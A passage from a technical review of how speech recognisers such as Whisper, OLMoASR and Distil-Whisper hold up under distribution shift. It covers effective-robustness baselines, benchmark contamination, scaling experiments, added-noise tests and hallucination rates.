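| large-v3 (1.55 billion) | 2.0% | 20.8% | +24.1 | −3.9 |

The large-v2 model has forty times as many parameters as tiny.en and makes over a third less error under shift, so it is the better choice for noisy meetings. However, its effective robustness (ρ) against the LibriSpeech-trained models is 30.5, compared with 33.2 for tiny.en, because its better reference score already predicts most of its improvement under shift.

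The two fitted lines have almost the same slope. At equal reference scores, a Whisper model has about four times the odds of transcribing a word correctly under shift as a LibriSpeech-trained model, and this factor is nearly the same at 39 million parameters as at 1.55 billion. Whatever gives Whisper its advantage over wav2vec 2.0 is therefore already present in the smallest model. Increasing the size mostly moves a model along the Whisper line, much as ordinary improvements moved image classifiers along theirs.

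The step from small.en to medium.en is an exception. Both models have an error rate of 3.1% on the reference set, but the error under shift drops from 23.3% to 21.4%, with an improvement on each of the five sets. By the definition of effective robustness, this is a gain of 1.9 points. The gain is fragile because the equal reference scores depend on the decoding method. The table uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next piece of text at every step. In Radford and colleagues' tables for beam search, which tracks several candidate transcripts at once, the two models have error rates of 3.2% and 3.0% on the reference set and 24.0% and 21.8% under shift. The family's slope would predict about half of that improvement under shift from the reference scores alone.

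The large models are all the same size. According to Radford and colleagues, large-v2 trained for 2.5 times as many passes through the data as large-v1, with added regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training examples. The reference score stayed at 2.7% and the error under shift fell by 0.8 points, so the change in training brought a small gain.

Large-v3, by contrast, has a reference error about a quarter lower than large-v2's but the same average error on the five shifted sets. Its relative robustness is therefore zero, and ρ falls by 6.4 points measured against the LibriSpeech-trained models and by 4.0 measured against the Whisper trend. The drop does not depend on the exact baseline, since it is 5.4 points against the seven pre-trained models alone, and large-v3 also lies 3.9 points below a trend line through the multilingual Whisper models.

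The average is unchanged because improvements on some sets offset losses on others. Large-v3 makes fewer errors than large-v2 on Common Voice and in both AMI conditions, but its WER rises from 25.5% to 26.8% on CHiME-6 and from 16.2% to 18.7% on CORAAL. The comparison also depends on which sets are included. WER falls from 17.6% to 14.0% on the CallHome telephone calls, but rises from 7.3% to 9.5% on VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches in the European Parliament. A developer who upgraded the recogniser in a voice filter because of the LibriSpeech score would get no average improvement across the five averaged sets, and worse transcripts for the speakers in CORAAL.

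Whether large-v3 counts as robust therefore depends on the baseline. It is 24 points better than predicted from LibriSpeech-trained models, which a reader could cite as evidence that large speech models cope well with unfamiliar audio, but nearly 4 points worse than predicted from the Whisper family. The LibriSpeech baseline is suitable for testing whether web-trained models differ from LibriSpeech-trained ones. The Whisper baseline is more useful for judging whether the next model in a series will do better under shift than its improved reference score suggests, which is what anyone relying on next year's model to make a filter more robust expects.

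The first baseline, trained on LibriSpeech, can be misleading for that purpose, as with the OLMoASR models. The medium model and the second version of the large model both have an average error of 22.7% under shift, but on LibriSpeech the medium model's error is 3.5% and the large model's is 2.7%. Measured against this baseline, the medium model looks more robust (ρ = 34.0, compared with 28.5 for the large model) only because it is worse at transcribing audiobooks.

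### LibriSpeech as the reference set

The first baseline also has the training-data mismatch that Shi and colleagues found with images. Unlike Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 Large was trained on LibriSpeech, which can inflate Whisper's ρ.

Models trained on standard research collections show how familiarity with LibriSpeech affects scores on it. OWSM is an open project that trains Whisper-style models on a mixture of such collections. In the tables of Ngo and colleagues, OWSM's medium model (version 3.1) has a WER of 2.4% on LibriSpeech test-clean, against 3.1% for Whisper medium.en. Whisper does better on FLEURS, a set of read sentences, with 5.0% against OWSM's 9.0%, and it also leads on the Switchboard telephone calls. Whisper medium.en may be the stronger recogniser overall, with less training on audiobooks. Using LibriSpeech alone to measure general accuracy would make it appear weaker, and its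 better results elsewhere would then look like greater robustness.

Whisper's lack of training on LibriSpeech could account for much of its measured advantage, though probably not all of it. For a rough estimate, suppose that Whisper large-v2, if trained on LibriSpeech as its rivals were, would have matched the lowest LibriSpeech error rate that Radford and colleagues cite, 1.4%. The baseline would then predict an accuracy of 62.3% under shift, and ρ would be 16.9 points instead of 30.5. Reducing ρ to zero would require a reference error of about 0.5%, far outside the range in which anyone has fitted the trend.

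The calculation corrects only one side of the mismatch. It does not account for the possibility that Whisper's web audio contains plenty of speech like that in the shifted sets, such as casual interviews and non-native accents. Radford and colleagues describe their data as covering many environments, recording set-ups and speakers. Common Voice may resemble such data more closely than LibriSpeech does. If so, Whisper's low error on Common Voice would show that it performs well on speech similar to its training data, and would offer little assurance about kinds of speech that the web audio lacks.

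Measuring this would require a second reference set, which isn't possible for Whisper because OpenAI has not released the training data. Outsiders also cannot check whether that data included the test recordings. Radford and colleagues compared transcripts to remove overlaps between the training data and TED-LIUM 3, a test set of TED talks at higher risk of overlap.

Both steps are possible for OLMoASR, a close relative of Whisper, because Ngo and colleagues published their code and the identifiers of the recordings and transcripts. A researcher could set aside some of the recordings before training, have people transcribe them carefully, and use them as the second reference set. The researcher could also train more models on mixtures of LibriSpeech and web audio to get the spread of scores needed to fit a plane instead of a line, as Shi and colleagues did. If OLMoASR's ρ then fell to near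 zero, web data would have widened the range of familiar speech without giving the model a more general ability to cope with unfamiliar speech. If a sizeable ρ remained, it would greatly strengthen the case for such an ability.

Anyone could also search the public transcripts for more of the test sets. Ngo and colleagues reported this check only for TED-LIUM 3, not for CORAAL or CHiME-6. They searched for shared runs of ten text units and found 286 contaminated transcripts out of 17 million. The result for OLMoASR might not apply to Whisper, whose recordings may differ, but it would give the first direct estimate of how much the choice of reference set matters for speech.

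### Recognisers released since Whisper

Newer recognisers make so few errors on LibriSpeech that it is becoming a poor reference for measuring effective robustness. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives the model a test-clean error rate 0.12 percentage points, or 8.9%, below that of its strongest rival, which implies error rates of about 1.2% and 1.3%. On the trend for LibriSpeech-trained models, even this difference changes the predicted accuracy under shift by nearly two percentage points. A few disputed words in the reference transcripts can therefore affect how robust a model appears.

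A low score may also partly reflect the benchmark itself. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) at the company Hume AI tested eleven open recognisers, including Whisper large-v3 and several released in 2025 and 2026. They looked for places where VoxPopuli's official transcript is wrong, since a recogniser that follows the sound should disagree with the transcript there. A panel of four recognisers unanimously flagged 1,113 such errors, and 93% of the flagged errors in a subset also appeared in human corrections.

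The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of these errors in the official transcripts. No model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced more than 10%, and Whisper large-v3 reproduced 2%. For example, the official transcripts often omit an audible "thank you" before "Mr President". In the test clips, Whisper always transcribed the "thank you", while five of the six models with the lowest WER never did. When the researchers cut the recording down to those opening words, the same five models transcribed them in 67% to 100% of cases. These models could recognise the words but left them out when the rest of the clip sounded like VoxPopuli.

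Lebryk and colleagues silenced spoken numbers in LibriSpeech recordings and checked whether the models still transcribed them. The top models produced the missing number about 40% of the time. Several models did so slightly less often on new recordings by 14 LibriVox readers who became active only after all the models had been trained. The cause remains unclear. Official overlap between training and test speakers did not explain the VoxPopuli results, and developers disclose too little about their data to distinguish memorisation from other causes, for example choosing among trial models by their benchmark scores.

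Adaptation to a benchmark can distort ρ in either direction. If a model has adapted to LibriSpeech, its reference error is too low, so the baseline predicts too low an error on the shifted set and ρ comes out too small. If it has adapted to VoxPopuli and a researcher uses VoxPopuli as a shifted set, ρ comes out too large. The second error also affects rankings. Newer models lead Whisper large-v3 on the public leaderboard of Srivastav and colleagues, but VoxPopuli is one of its test sets, so part of that lead may reflect adaptation to the benchmark. A possible remedy is a reference set like the new LibriVox recordings, which resembles LibriSpeech but which no existing model can have trained on. It would remove the effects of the specific recordings, though models trained on audiobooks would still have more practice with the style.

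Tests on material outside the usual benchmarks still find large drops in accuracy. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems, both proprietary and open, in four languages. In English, the average WER was 4.1% on clean FLEURS recordings and 19.9% on spontaneous conversation with no added distortion. The character error rate in Japanese rose from 5.1% to 19.7%. The systems' rankings changed considerably between languages, and good performance under one condition did not reliably predict good performance under another. Without a baseline trend, these results don't show how large a drop to expect from a given FLEURS score. They do show that a gap between read and conversational speech remains after several years of progress since Whisper.

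Whether a newer model outperforms Whisper also depends on how many languages the test covers. *Emilia2* (2026), a paper on a speech dataset, reproduces published scores for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Whisper large-v3. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the newer model, has a lower average error on FLEURS in 12 languages (4.90% against 5.27%) but a higher average error on an extended set of 30 languages (12.60% against 8.16%).

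### Size, data and recipe

Released models differ in several ways at once, which limits what comparing them can explain. Parakeet TDT v2, a recogniser from Nvidia, has 600 million parameters and was trained on about 120,000 hours of English. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) reports its word accuracy on test-clean as 98.31%, a WER of 1.69%. Whisper large-v2 has more than twice the parameters and over five times the training audio, but a higher WER of 2.7%. The models also differ in architecture, and Parakeet was pre-trained on untranscribed speech, as wav2vec 2.0 was. The comparison shows that model size and hours of training audio do not determine a LibriSpeech score, but it cannot show which of the other differences matters.

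Two older Nvidia models in the tables of Radford and colleagues are just as hard to interpret. Conformer-CTC Large has a reference error of 2.1% and an average error of 21.4% on the five shifted sets, which puts it close to Whisper large-v3, although it was not trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of web audio. The extra-large Conformer-Transducer has a lower reference error, 1.5%, but a higher average error under shift, 26.0%. The two models differ in decoder as well as size, so this comparison does not establish that a larger model is less robust. Both were trained on a mixture of existing datasets, and if that mixture includes Common Voice, their low error on it is not evidence of robustness.

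Changing how a model decodes can shift its position relative to the trend, even when its weights stay the same. When Radford and colleagues switched Whisper's multilingual medium model from greedy decoding to beam search with fallback settings, its reference error fell from 2.9% to 2.7%, but its error on distant meeting microphones rose from 36.0% to 43.0%. Its average error across the five sets rose from 21.2% to 22.6%. The difference is comparable to the gain from small.en to medium.en.

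Outsiders cannot establish how much data large-v3 was trained on. Ngo and colleagues refer to about a million hours of weakly labelled audio, meaning audio with unchecked transcripts, while *MDM-ASR* (2026), a paper on faster decoding, puts Whisper's training set at about five million hours. The two figures may measure different things, but both exceed the 680,000 hours used for the earlier models, so large-v3 had more data than large-v2. The two models have the same number of parameters, and large-v3 had no lower average error on the five shifted sets. This is reason to doubt that more data always helps under shift, but the extra hours may also have differed in quality or language. Separating these explanations requires training models that differ in only one respect.

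## Training experiments that vary data and model size

Training experiments can separate causes that comparisons of released models cannot. Researchers train the same network several times, changing only the hours of audio or the number of parameters, and test every version on the same recordings. Most of these experiments find that scaling helps, but researchers define improvement differently.

### Three meanings of "scaling helps"

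A larger model, or one with more training data, might improve in any of these ways:

- **Lower error under shift.** It transcribes unfamiliar speech better than the smaller model did, so its relative robustness τ is positive.
- **Higher effective robustness.** It also beats the accuracy that its own reference score predicts by a wider margin, so ρ rises.
- **A smaller gap.** It loses fewer points of accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar speech.

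From Whisper tiny.en to large-v2, the error under shift falls, and the gap between that error and the error on LibriSpeech narrows from 27.5 points to 18.1. But effective robustness (ρ), measured against the LibriSpeech-trained models, falls slightly.

A gap in percentage points tends to narrow as models improve, even if their robustness stays the same. Under the invented shift that halves every ordinary model's odds of a right answer, models with reference accuracies of 80%, 90% and 94% lose 13.3, 8.2 and 5.3 points, although all three lie exactly on the baseline and have a ρ of zero. From Whisper tiny.en to large-v2, the gap shrinks in points but grows as a ratio, from about 6 times as many errors under shift as on LibriSpeech to nearly 8 times as many.

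### More hours of audio

To measure the effect of dataset size, Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized Whisper models on between 0.5% and 8% of their dataset and compared them with one trained on all of it. The English figures below are averages over 12 datasets whose training examples the models had not used.

| Hours of training audio | English WER | Multilingual WER |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
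| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first fourfold increase in training data cuts English error by 16 points, while the last 12.5-fold increase cuts it by one. Radford and colleagues suggest that the full-data model may be too small or too briefly trained to use all the hours, or that more data now improves recognition little, perhaps because English error rates are nearing those of human transcribers. The models with less data also stopped training early, so training length varied too.

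These results support the claim that more training data lowers error under shift, but they do not show that it raises effective robustness, because each model has only a single English average and no separate reference score. Ordinary improvement could account for the whole drop in error. Going from 30.5% to 9.9% error multiplies the odds of a correct word by four. If the slope of the Whisper family's trend also applied to this average, a fivefold rise in the odds on LibriSpeech would predict that gain. The full-data medium model has a LibriSpeech error of 2.9%, so the 3,405-hour model would lie on the same trend if its LibriSpeech error were about 13%. If its error were lower than that, the extra data would have raised effective robustness, and if it were higher, the extra data would have reduced it.

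Ngo and colleagues trained a 74-million-parameter OLMoASR model on each of six portions of their web audio, from about 50,000 hours to a million, and every model processed the same total amount. Judging by their training settings, that total was about 2.2 million hours, or some 45 passes through the smallest portion and two through the full set. The experiment therefore compares new audio with repeated audio, and new audio was only slightly better. Twenty times as much distinct audio lowered the average error by 2.1 points on 14 sets of short recordings and by 0.6 points on seven sets of long ones.

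The gain on short recordings was also uneven. Error fell by 0.9 points as the training data grew to 220,000 hours, stayed level up to 880,000, and then fell by another 1.5 points with the last 15% of the data. Such a large drop, right after a fourfold increase in data had brought no improvement, may partly be chance variation between training runs. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that 74 million parameters may be too few to benefit from so much audio.

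They also retrained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 680,000 hours instead of 440,000, and the published scores are enough to calculate ρ for this pair. Average error on the five shifted sets in their robustness comparison fell from 23.1% to 22.7%, while LibriSpeech error rose from 2.6% to 2.7%. Measured against the LibriSpeech-trained baseline, ρ increased by about 1.2 points. Only 0.4 points of this increase came from better transcription under shift, and the rest came from the slightly worse LibriSpeech score.

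### The source and quality of the audio

Removing bad transcripts lowered error far more than adding hours did. In experiments with the 39-million-parameter model, Ngo and colleagues began with two million hours of English web audio, filtered only by language, and got an average error of 37.2% on the 14 short test sets. Removing transcripts with repeated lines, a common flaw in machine-made captions, left 1.2 million hours and reduced the error to 22.7%. Another filter compared each uploaded transcript with a machine transcript of the same audio and discarded pairs that disagreed strongly. Used alone, it left 0.9 million hours, less than half the original data, and reduced the error to 20.7%. The number of training hours is therefore a poor guide to how a recogniser will perform on new speech.

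In another experiment, Ngo and colleagues trained a 244-million-parameter model either on web audio or on the English part of OWSM's mixture of research collections, matching the total audio processed at 113,000, 226,000 and 452,000 hours. Because the research mixture includes the training portions of several test sets, they measured robustness on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, which are not in the mixture, and used LibriSpeech as the reference. The web-trained models had lower error on both sets. They were also more accurate than the trend through the three research-trained models predicted, which indicates effective robustness relative to those models.

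This is good evidence that the source of the audio matters for error under shift. The evidence on effective robustness is weaker, partly because the baseline has only three models. LibriSpeech also matches the research mixture better than it matches the web audio, and Shi and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch made image models look more robust. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the source of the audio from the amount. The research mixture has only 113,000 hours, so the larger totals repeat it two and four times, while the web-trained model keeps getting new audio. Only the comparison at 113,000 hours uses equal amounts of both total and unique audio.

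Variety within the data may explain why extra hours only sometimes help. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained 13 recognition and translation models on public speech data in 150 languages. In one series, they kept the model size at one billion parameters and increased the data from 11,250 to 180,000 hours, all sampled from the same 25 collections. Error soon stopped falling for many languages and rose for a few. When they added 180,000 hours of YouTube audio from the YODAS collection, error fell sharply for Korean, Polish and Dutch, among others. They conclude that more data without more diversity quickly stops helping.

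The amount of data in each language complicates this conclusion. YODAS increased the Korean data about twelvefold, from 1,000 hours to nearly 12,000, so the improvement could come from the added quantity alone. Dutch is a better test because its data grew by only 70%, less than in any of the earlier doublings. Even the Dutch result does not concern distribution shift in the strict sense, because Chen and colleagues tested on FLEURS, whose training portion was among the 25 collections.

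### Larger models

Radford and colleagues worried that a larger model might do worse on unfamiliar speech because it has more capacity to learn the quirks of its training data. The first five sizes of their multilingual models allow a fair test, since they share the same data and training schedule. Average error on the 13 test sets other than LibriSpeech test-clean fell with size, from 25.4% for the smallest model to 20.0%, 14.8%, 13.0% and 12.9%, though doubling the parameters from medium to large gained only 0.1 points. LibriSpeech error also fell, from 7.6% to 2.7%, so most of the gain is what that improvement would predict, as in the English-only family.

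A model's size also affected how much it gained from varied training. When Radford and colleagues matched the computation spent on English, small models trained on many languages and tasks transcribed English worse than English-only models, but the largest ones transcribed it slightly better. An experiment that tests data diversity only on small models could therefore miss a benefit that appears in larger ones.

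Chen and colleagues extended the range of sizes much further, from 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters, all trained on the same 180,000 hours. They describe the results with a power law,

WER(N) = β · N^α

where N is the number of parameters and β and α are constants fitted separately for each language. (This β has nothing to do with the baseline trend.) With a negative α, each doubling of N multiplies the error by the same factor, 2 to the power α. On English FLEURS, the error fell from 16.8% to 7.7% over a 72-fold increase in size. Those two endpoints imply an α of about −0.18, or 12% fewer errors with each doubling. The actual steps were less regular: the first doubling removed 30% of the errors and the step from 4 to 9 billion parameters removed none. For typical languages the law accounted for about 95% of the variation between sizes. It leaves out the minimum error that scaling laws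 for training loss usually include, so it predicts a WER close to zero for a large enough model. Mistakes in the official transcripts would prevent that.

The 9-billion-parameter model also had about half the average error of the smallest model on six English test sets, 6.3% against 12.1%. Chen and colleagues present this as a test of robustness to different domains, since the sets include audiobooks, meetings, talks and financial calls. But all six collections appear in their list of training data. The experiment shows that larger models do better across a wide range of familiar speech, which is not the subject of any of the three claims about scaling.

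Their tests on material outside the training data gave more mixed results. None of the models had trained on Quechua, an indigenous language of Peru. The smallest model got 36.9% of characters wrong and the largest 41.3%, with no steady trend in between. When the researchers put three transcribed Quechua recordings before each test recording, the error fell to 34.5% for the smallest model and 28.1% for the largest. Larger size therefore helped more when the models had examples to learn from. The researchers also tested sentences that switch between English and another language. Larger models improved mainly where both languages use the Latin alphabet, and they did not improve at all on sentences mixing English and Chinese. An unknown language is a more extreme shift than an unfamiliar accent or headset, so these results do not predict how size would affect an English voice-chat filter. They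 do show that a smooth scaling law on familiar data may not hold on unfamiliar data.

Larger models' mistakes were also more plausible. Chen and colleagues gave the models Thai, Afrikaans and Vietnamese speech labelled as English, and thirteen volunteers rated how much sense the resulting English made on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.9 for the smallest model and 4.8 for the 9-billion-parameter one, which turned an Afrikaans sentence about the citizens of Vatican City into "All the birds catch the worm." The test was artificial, and the researchers left out recordings that rarely produced sensible English. Still, it suggests a drawback of scale that WER does not measure. In a cascade, garbled text may alert a reviewer that recognition has failed, but a fluent, harmless sentence would not.

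Later studies scale speech encoders and parts of speech models built on language models, as well as recognisers. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) scales the wav2vec 2.0 encoder from 300 million to 7 billion parameters because it was unclear whether encoders stop improving at about 2 billion. It uses 4.3 million hours of speech in over 1,600 languages. *Scaling Speech Tokenizers with Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) examines tokenizers, which turn speech into units that a language model can process. The largest version, with 1.61 billion parameters, reproduced the original sound best, but the 1.12-billion-parameter version gave the most accurate recognition. The paper suggests that too much capacity may favour fine acoustic detail over the more abstract features that recognition needs.

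Predicting how scale affects a particular task is also difficult. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes the training loss of speech-generating models with a scaling law. In initial trials, the usual ways of predicting task scores from such a law gave large errors. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026), which studies models that match sound with text, found that speech, music and other sounds scale in significantly different ways. A developer therefore can't assume that an overall scaling curve for audio applies to speech, let alone to detecting threats in speech.

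*Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) varies the width and training data of a speech recogniser that runs the same layers repeatedly. After training on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, the model had an error rate of 11.34% on test-clean and 31.84% on the harder "other" test set. With 960 hours, the two rates were 4.59% and 11.75%, so the gap between them narrowed from 20.5 points to 7.2. This does not establish a gain in robustness, because the standard 100-hour training set contains only "clean" speech, while the 960 hours also include the "other" kind. The ratio between the two error rates also hardly changed, falling from 2.8 to 2.6.

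### Smaller copies of a large model

Distillation reduces model size by training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, kept the encoder of Whisper large-v2 unchanged and reduced its decoder from 32 layers to two. They trained this student to reproduce the teacher's transcripts and word probabilities on about 21,000 hours of speech from nine public datasets. They discarded any clip on which the teacher's transcript differed from the dataset's own by more than 10% WER. The student has half the parameters of its teacher and runs 5.8 times as fast.

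The student model keeps most of the teacher's accuracy on unfamiliar speech, with an average error of 10.1% on four held-out datasets against the teacher's 9.1%. Its error is higher than the teacher's on FLEURS (6.3% against 4.2%) but lower on SPGISpeech, a collection of financial meetings (3.3% against 3.8%). Whisper medium.en, which has about as many parameters as the student but runs more slowly, averages 9.5%.

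Gandhi and colleagues describe the student's effective robustness as comparable to the teacher's. Their reference set is GigaSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos, on which the student has 10.5% error and the teacher 10.7%. They report that the student's average error is 10.7% higher than the teacher's in relative terms, but this average includes GigaSpeech. Over the four shifted sets alone, the difference is about 14%. The student does slightly better on the reference set but has one percentage point more error under shift, so it has lost at least a point of effective robustness.

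Their training experiments are more informative about scale, because they report errors on both familiar and unfamiliar data. One series varies the training data of the two-layer student from 435 hours to 21,770, and another varies the number of layers. A line fitted on the logit scale to the seven data sizes accounts for 99% of their variation:

β(x) = expit(2.006 · logit(x) − 1.329)

The last column shows the error under shift that this line predicts from the error on familiar data.

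| Model | Familiar WER | Unfamiliar WER | Predicted WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 decoder layers, 435 hours | 17.1% | 13.8% | 13.7% |
| 2 decoder layers, 3,483 hours | 13.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| 2 decoder layers, 21,770 hours | 12.6% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| 4 decoder layers | 12.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 8 decoder layers | 11.6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 16 decoder layers | 11.3% | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| 2 decoder layers, half the encoder | 16.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
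| Teacher (Whisper large-v2) | 12.8% | 5.3% | 7.5% |

Adding decoder layers moved the students along the same line as adding data, to within 0.3 points. Both changes lowered error under shift, but neither clearly raised effective robustness. Halving the encoder made the student much less accurate on all speech, but it did 1.5 points better on unfamiliar speech than the line predicts. This result comes from one model and may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that size itself raises effective robustness.

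The gap between error rates on familiar and unfamiliar data is not a useful measure of robustness here. The student models make fewer errors on unfamiliar speech because the familiar test sets, which include meetings and telephone calls, are harder. As training data increased from 435 to 21,770 hours, the error rate on unfamiliar speech went from 3.3 to 5.2 points below the rate on familiar speech.

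The teacher does 2.2 points better on unfamiliar speech than the line predicts, but this may not mean that the students lost robustness. Only the students had trained on the familiar collections, so the teacher's 12.8% error on them is a zero-shot score. Training on those collections would probably have lowered that error, and the line would then predict a lower error on unfamiliar speech too. If the teacher's error on the familiar collections fell to about 11%, its 2.2-point advantage would almost disappear.

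## Tests with added noise and counts of invented text

The recordings compared so far differ from LibriSpeech in many ways at once, so a high error rate does not show which difference caused the errors. When an experimenter adds noise to a clean recording, everything else stays the same, including the speaker, the words and the correct transcript, so the noise must cause any extra errors. The experimenter can also raise the noise level step by step to find where recognition fails.

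Speech with added noise is less realistic than speech recorded in a noisy place. People in a loud bar raise their voices and repeat themselves, but mixing bar noise into an audiobook doesn't change how the narrator speaks. The experimenter also chooses which changes to test, so a model that handles all of them may still fail on one the experimenter didn't anticipate.

### Noise mixed into audiobooks

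The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) gives the level of added noise in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

Radford and colleagues added noise to LibriSpeech test-clean and compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech, including two trained on a mix of LibriSpeech and other datasets. They used white noise (a steady hiss) and pub noise, which includes indistinct chatter in a crowded room. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

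At an SNR of 40 dB, many of the 14 models beat Whisper. Their accuracy fell faster than Whisper's as the noise grew, and Whisper beat them all in pub noise at SNRs below 10 dB. The two models trained on the mixture did best in low noise. The next best model, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech alone, lost accuracy even faster.

In one respect this is better evidence than the matched pair of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The models that beat Whisper on the reference condition, near-clean audio, did worse than Whisper under shift, so Whisper has higher effective robustness than they do on any baseline that rises with reference accuracy. The objection to LibriSpeech as a reference set is also weaker here, since the noisy recordings are still audiobooks and should favour models that trained on audiobooks. But Whisper's web audio probably includes many noisy recordings, so pub noise may be fairly familiar to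 Whisper while being a shift for the other models.

### Speech Robust Bench

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Robust Bench*, assembled 114 perturbations, or artificial changes to a recording. Among them are background sounds at four levels, echo, the acoustics of different rooms, filters, changes of speed and pitch, and computer-generated voices. The benchmark also includes real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. It measures how far each model falls from its own score on clean speech:

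WER degradation = WER on changed speech − WER on clean speech

To average over many conditions, Shah and colleagues divide the degradation under each condition by an estimate of how badly that condition damages the sound. The estimate comes from models that predict how people would rate the recording. An error on slightly altered speech therefore counts for more than an error on speech that is almost inaudible.

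Whisper large-v2 had the lowest average degradation for English, 13.0 on this adjusted scale, compared with 15.0 for an Nvidia Parakeet model. Under white noise, however, Whisper degraded more than that Parakeet model, by 2.9 against 1.6. Nvidia's Canary, which topped the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, came fifth, mainly because of its results under echo, room acoustics, and changes in speed and pitch. Shah and colleagues infer that Whisper's training data may have included music, film soundtracks and speech from many kinds of room. If so, its lead comes partly from having been trained on similar audio.

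Whisper and a self-trained version of wav2vec 2.0 Large are another matched pair, with error rates of 8.0% and 7.7% on clean speech. Their average degradations are 13.0 and 33.5, a difference that general accuracy cannot explain.

Shah and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more robust than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones had trained on much more data. Hours of training audio made only a minor difference to degradation. Whisper's base model, with 74 million parameters and 680,000 hours of audio, scored 33.6. HuBERT XL, a much larger model pre-trained on 60,000 hours, scored 33.5. Larger models were more robust within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, but not within the HuBERT family.

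This is consistent with the premise that scale raises effective robustness but does not establish it, because the metric is the gap between clean and changed speech, which can narrow through ordinary improvement alone. Shah and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to degrade less. The benefit of size is also uneven. From Whisper medium to large-v2, average degradation falls by 2.4 points, about 1.7 of which come from the category of routine audio processing, such as filtering and resampling.

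Whisper was robust to natural shift, but on deliberately crafted inputs it did worse than some models that it easily beat on ordinary recordings.

### Whether artificial changes predict natural ones

Taori and colleagues found that image models' robustness to synthetic changes predicted their robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Shah and colleagues' scores cover both kinds of shift, so they allow a rough check for speech. In the table, "artificial changes" averages six categories with equal weight, from white noise to computer-generated voices, and "real recordings" averages accented speech and recordings from near and distant microphones at social gatherings. Lower degradation is better.

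| Model | Clean WER | Degradation, artificial changes | Degradation, real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 5.1 | 29.0 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 5.9% | 6.0 | 33.2 |
| Parakeet CTC | 6.0% | 7.8 | 32.2 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 8.1 | 29.9 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 10.2 | 32.1 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 20.3 | 59.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 7.7% | 20.5 | 59.4 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 26.7 | 47.3 |
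| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 9.7% | 27.3 | 72.6 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.89, so artificial changes look far more informative here than they were for images. However, most of the correlation comes from the gap between the five best models and the other four. Among the best five, Parakeet RNN-T comes second on artificial changes and last on real recordings. Whisper base does worse than HuBERT XL on artificial changes but much better on real recordings.

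Nine models are too few for a firm answer. General accuracy also influences these figures, whereas Taori and colleagues removed its influence by correlating effective robustness. On this evidence, a test with artificial noise can rule out a weak recogniser, but a developer choosing between two good ones for a voice filter still needs to test them on recordings of real conversation.

### Text that nobody spoke

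Average WER also does not show what kinds of errors a model makes. On accented Spanish, Canary's WER was 205 percentage points higher than on clean Spanish audiobooks. Only inserted words can push WER above 100%, so Canary must have inserted more words than the speakers said.

Researchers call invented text of this kind a hallucination. It differs from a mishearing, such as "this guy" for "the sky", where the wrong words resemble what was said. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) told annotators to mark any text that sounded nothing like the audio. Whisper's decoder fills in likely words, so it can continue a sentence after the speaker has stopped.

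WER does not distinguish hallucinations from other errors because it counts wrong words regardless of their cause. If a recogniser adds "I will kill you" to a flawless transcript of 100 words, the WER is 4%, the same as for four misheard articles. WER is undefined for silence, because the correct transcript has no words and the formula divides by zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that any text produced from silence is a hallucination. Ordinary WER benchmarks leave such clips out.

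*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* therefore introduces the hallucination error rate (HER):

HER = outputs with a hallucination / all outputs

A language model, GPT-4o mini, compares each output with the correct transcript and decides whether it contains a hallucination, some other error or no error. The researchers tested 20 recognisers on up to 1,000 clips from each dataset. These are some of the results for Whisper large-v3:

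| Test set | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| SPGISpeech (financial meetings) | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| GLOBE (general speech) | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| US Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Primock57 (medical consultations) | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| AMI meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |

The transcripts of the court hearings and the medical consultations have almost the same WER, but the judge model found over three times as many hallucinations in the court transcripts. Similar WERs therefore don't mean that the two sets of transcripts are equally trustworthy.

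To relate the two rates to distribution shift, the researchers measured how far each dataset lies from LibriSpeech inside the recogniser. Each of its L layers turns speech into vectors, h. They averaged these over a dataset and compared the averages:

distance = (1/L) · Σ ‖mean h on LibriSpeech − mean h on the new dataset‖²

The distance is summed over the layers. HER rose with it, with a correlation of 0.91, slightly stronger than for WER. So hallucinations become more common as speech gets less familiar, at least as regularly as ordinary errors do. But the correlation compares datasets rather than models with equal reference scores, so it does not measure effective robustness.

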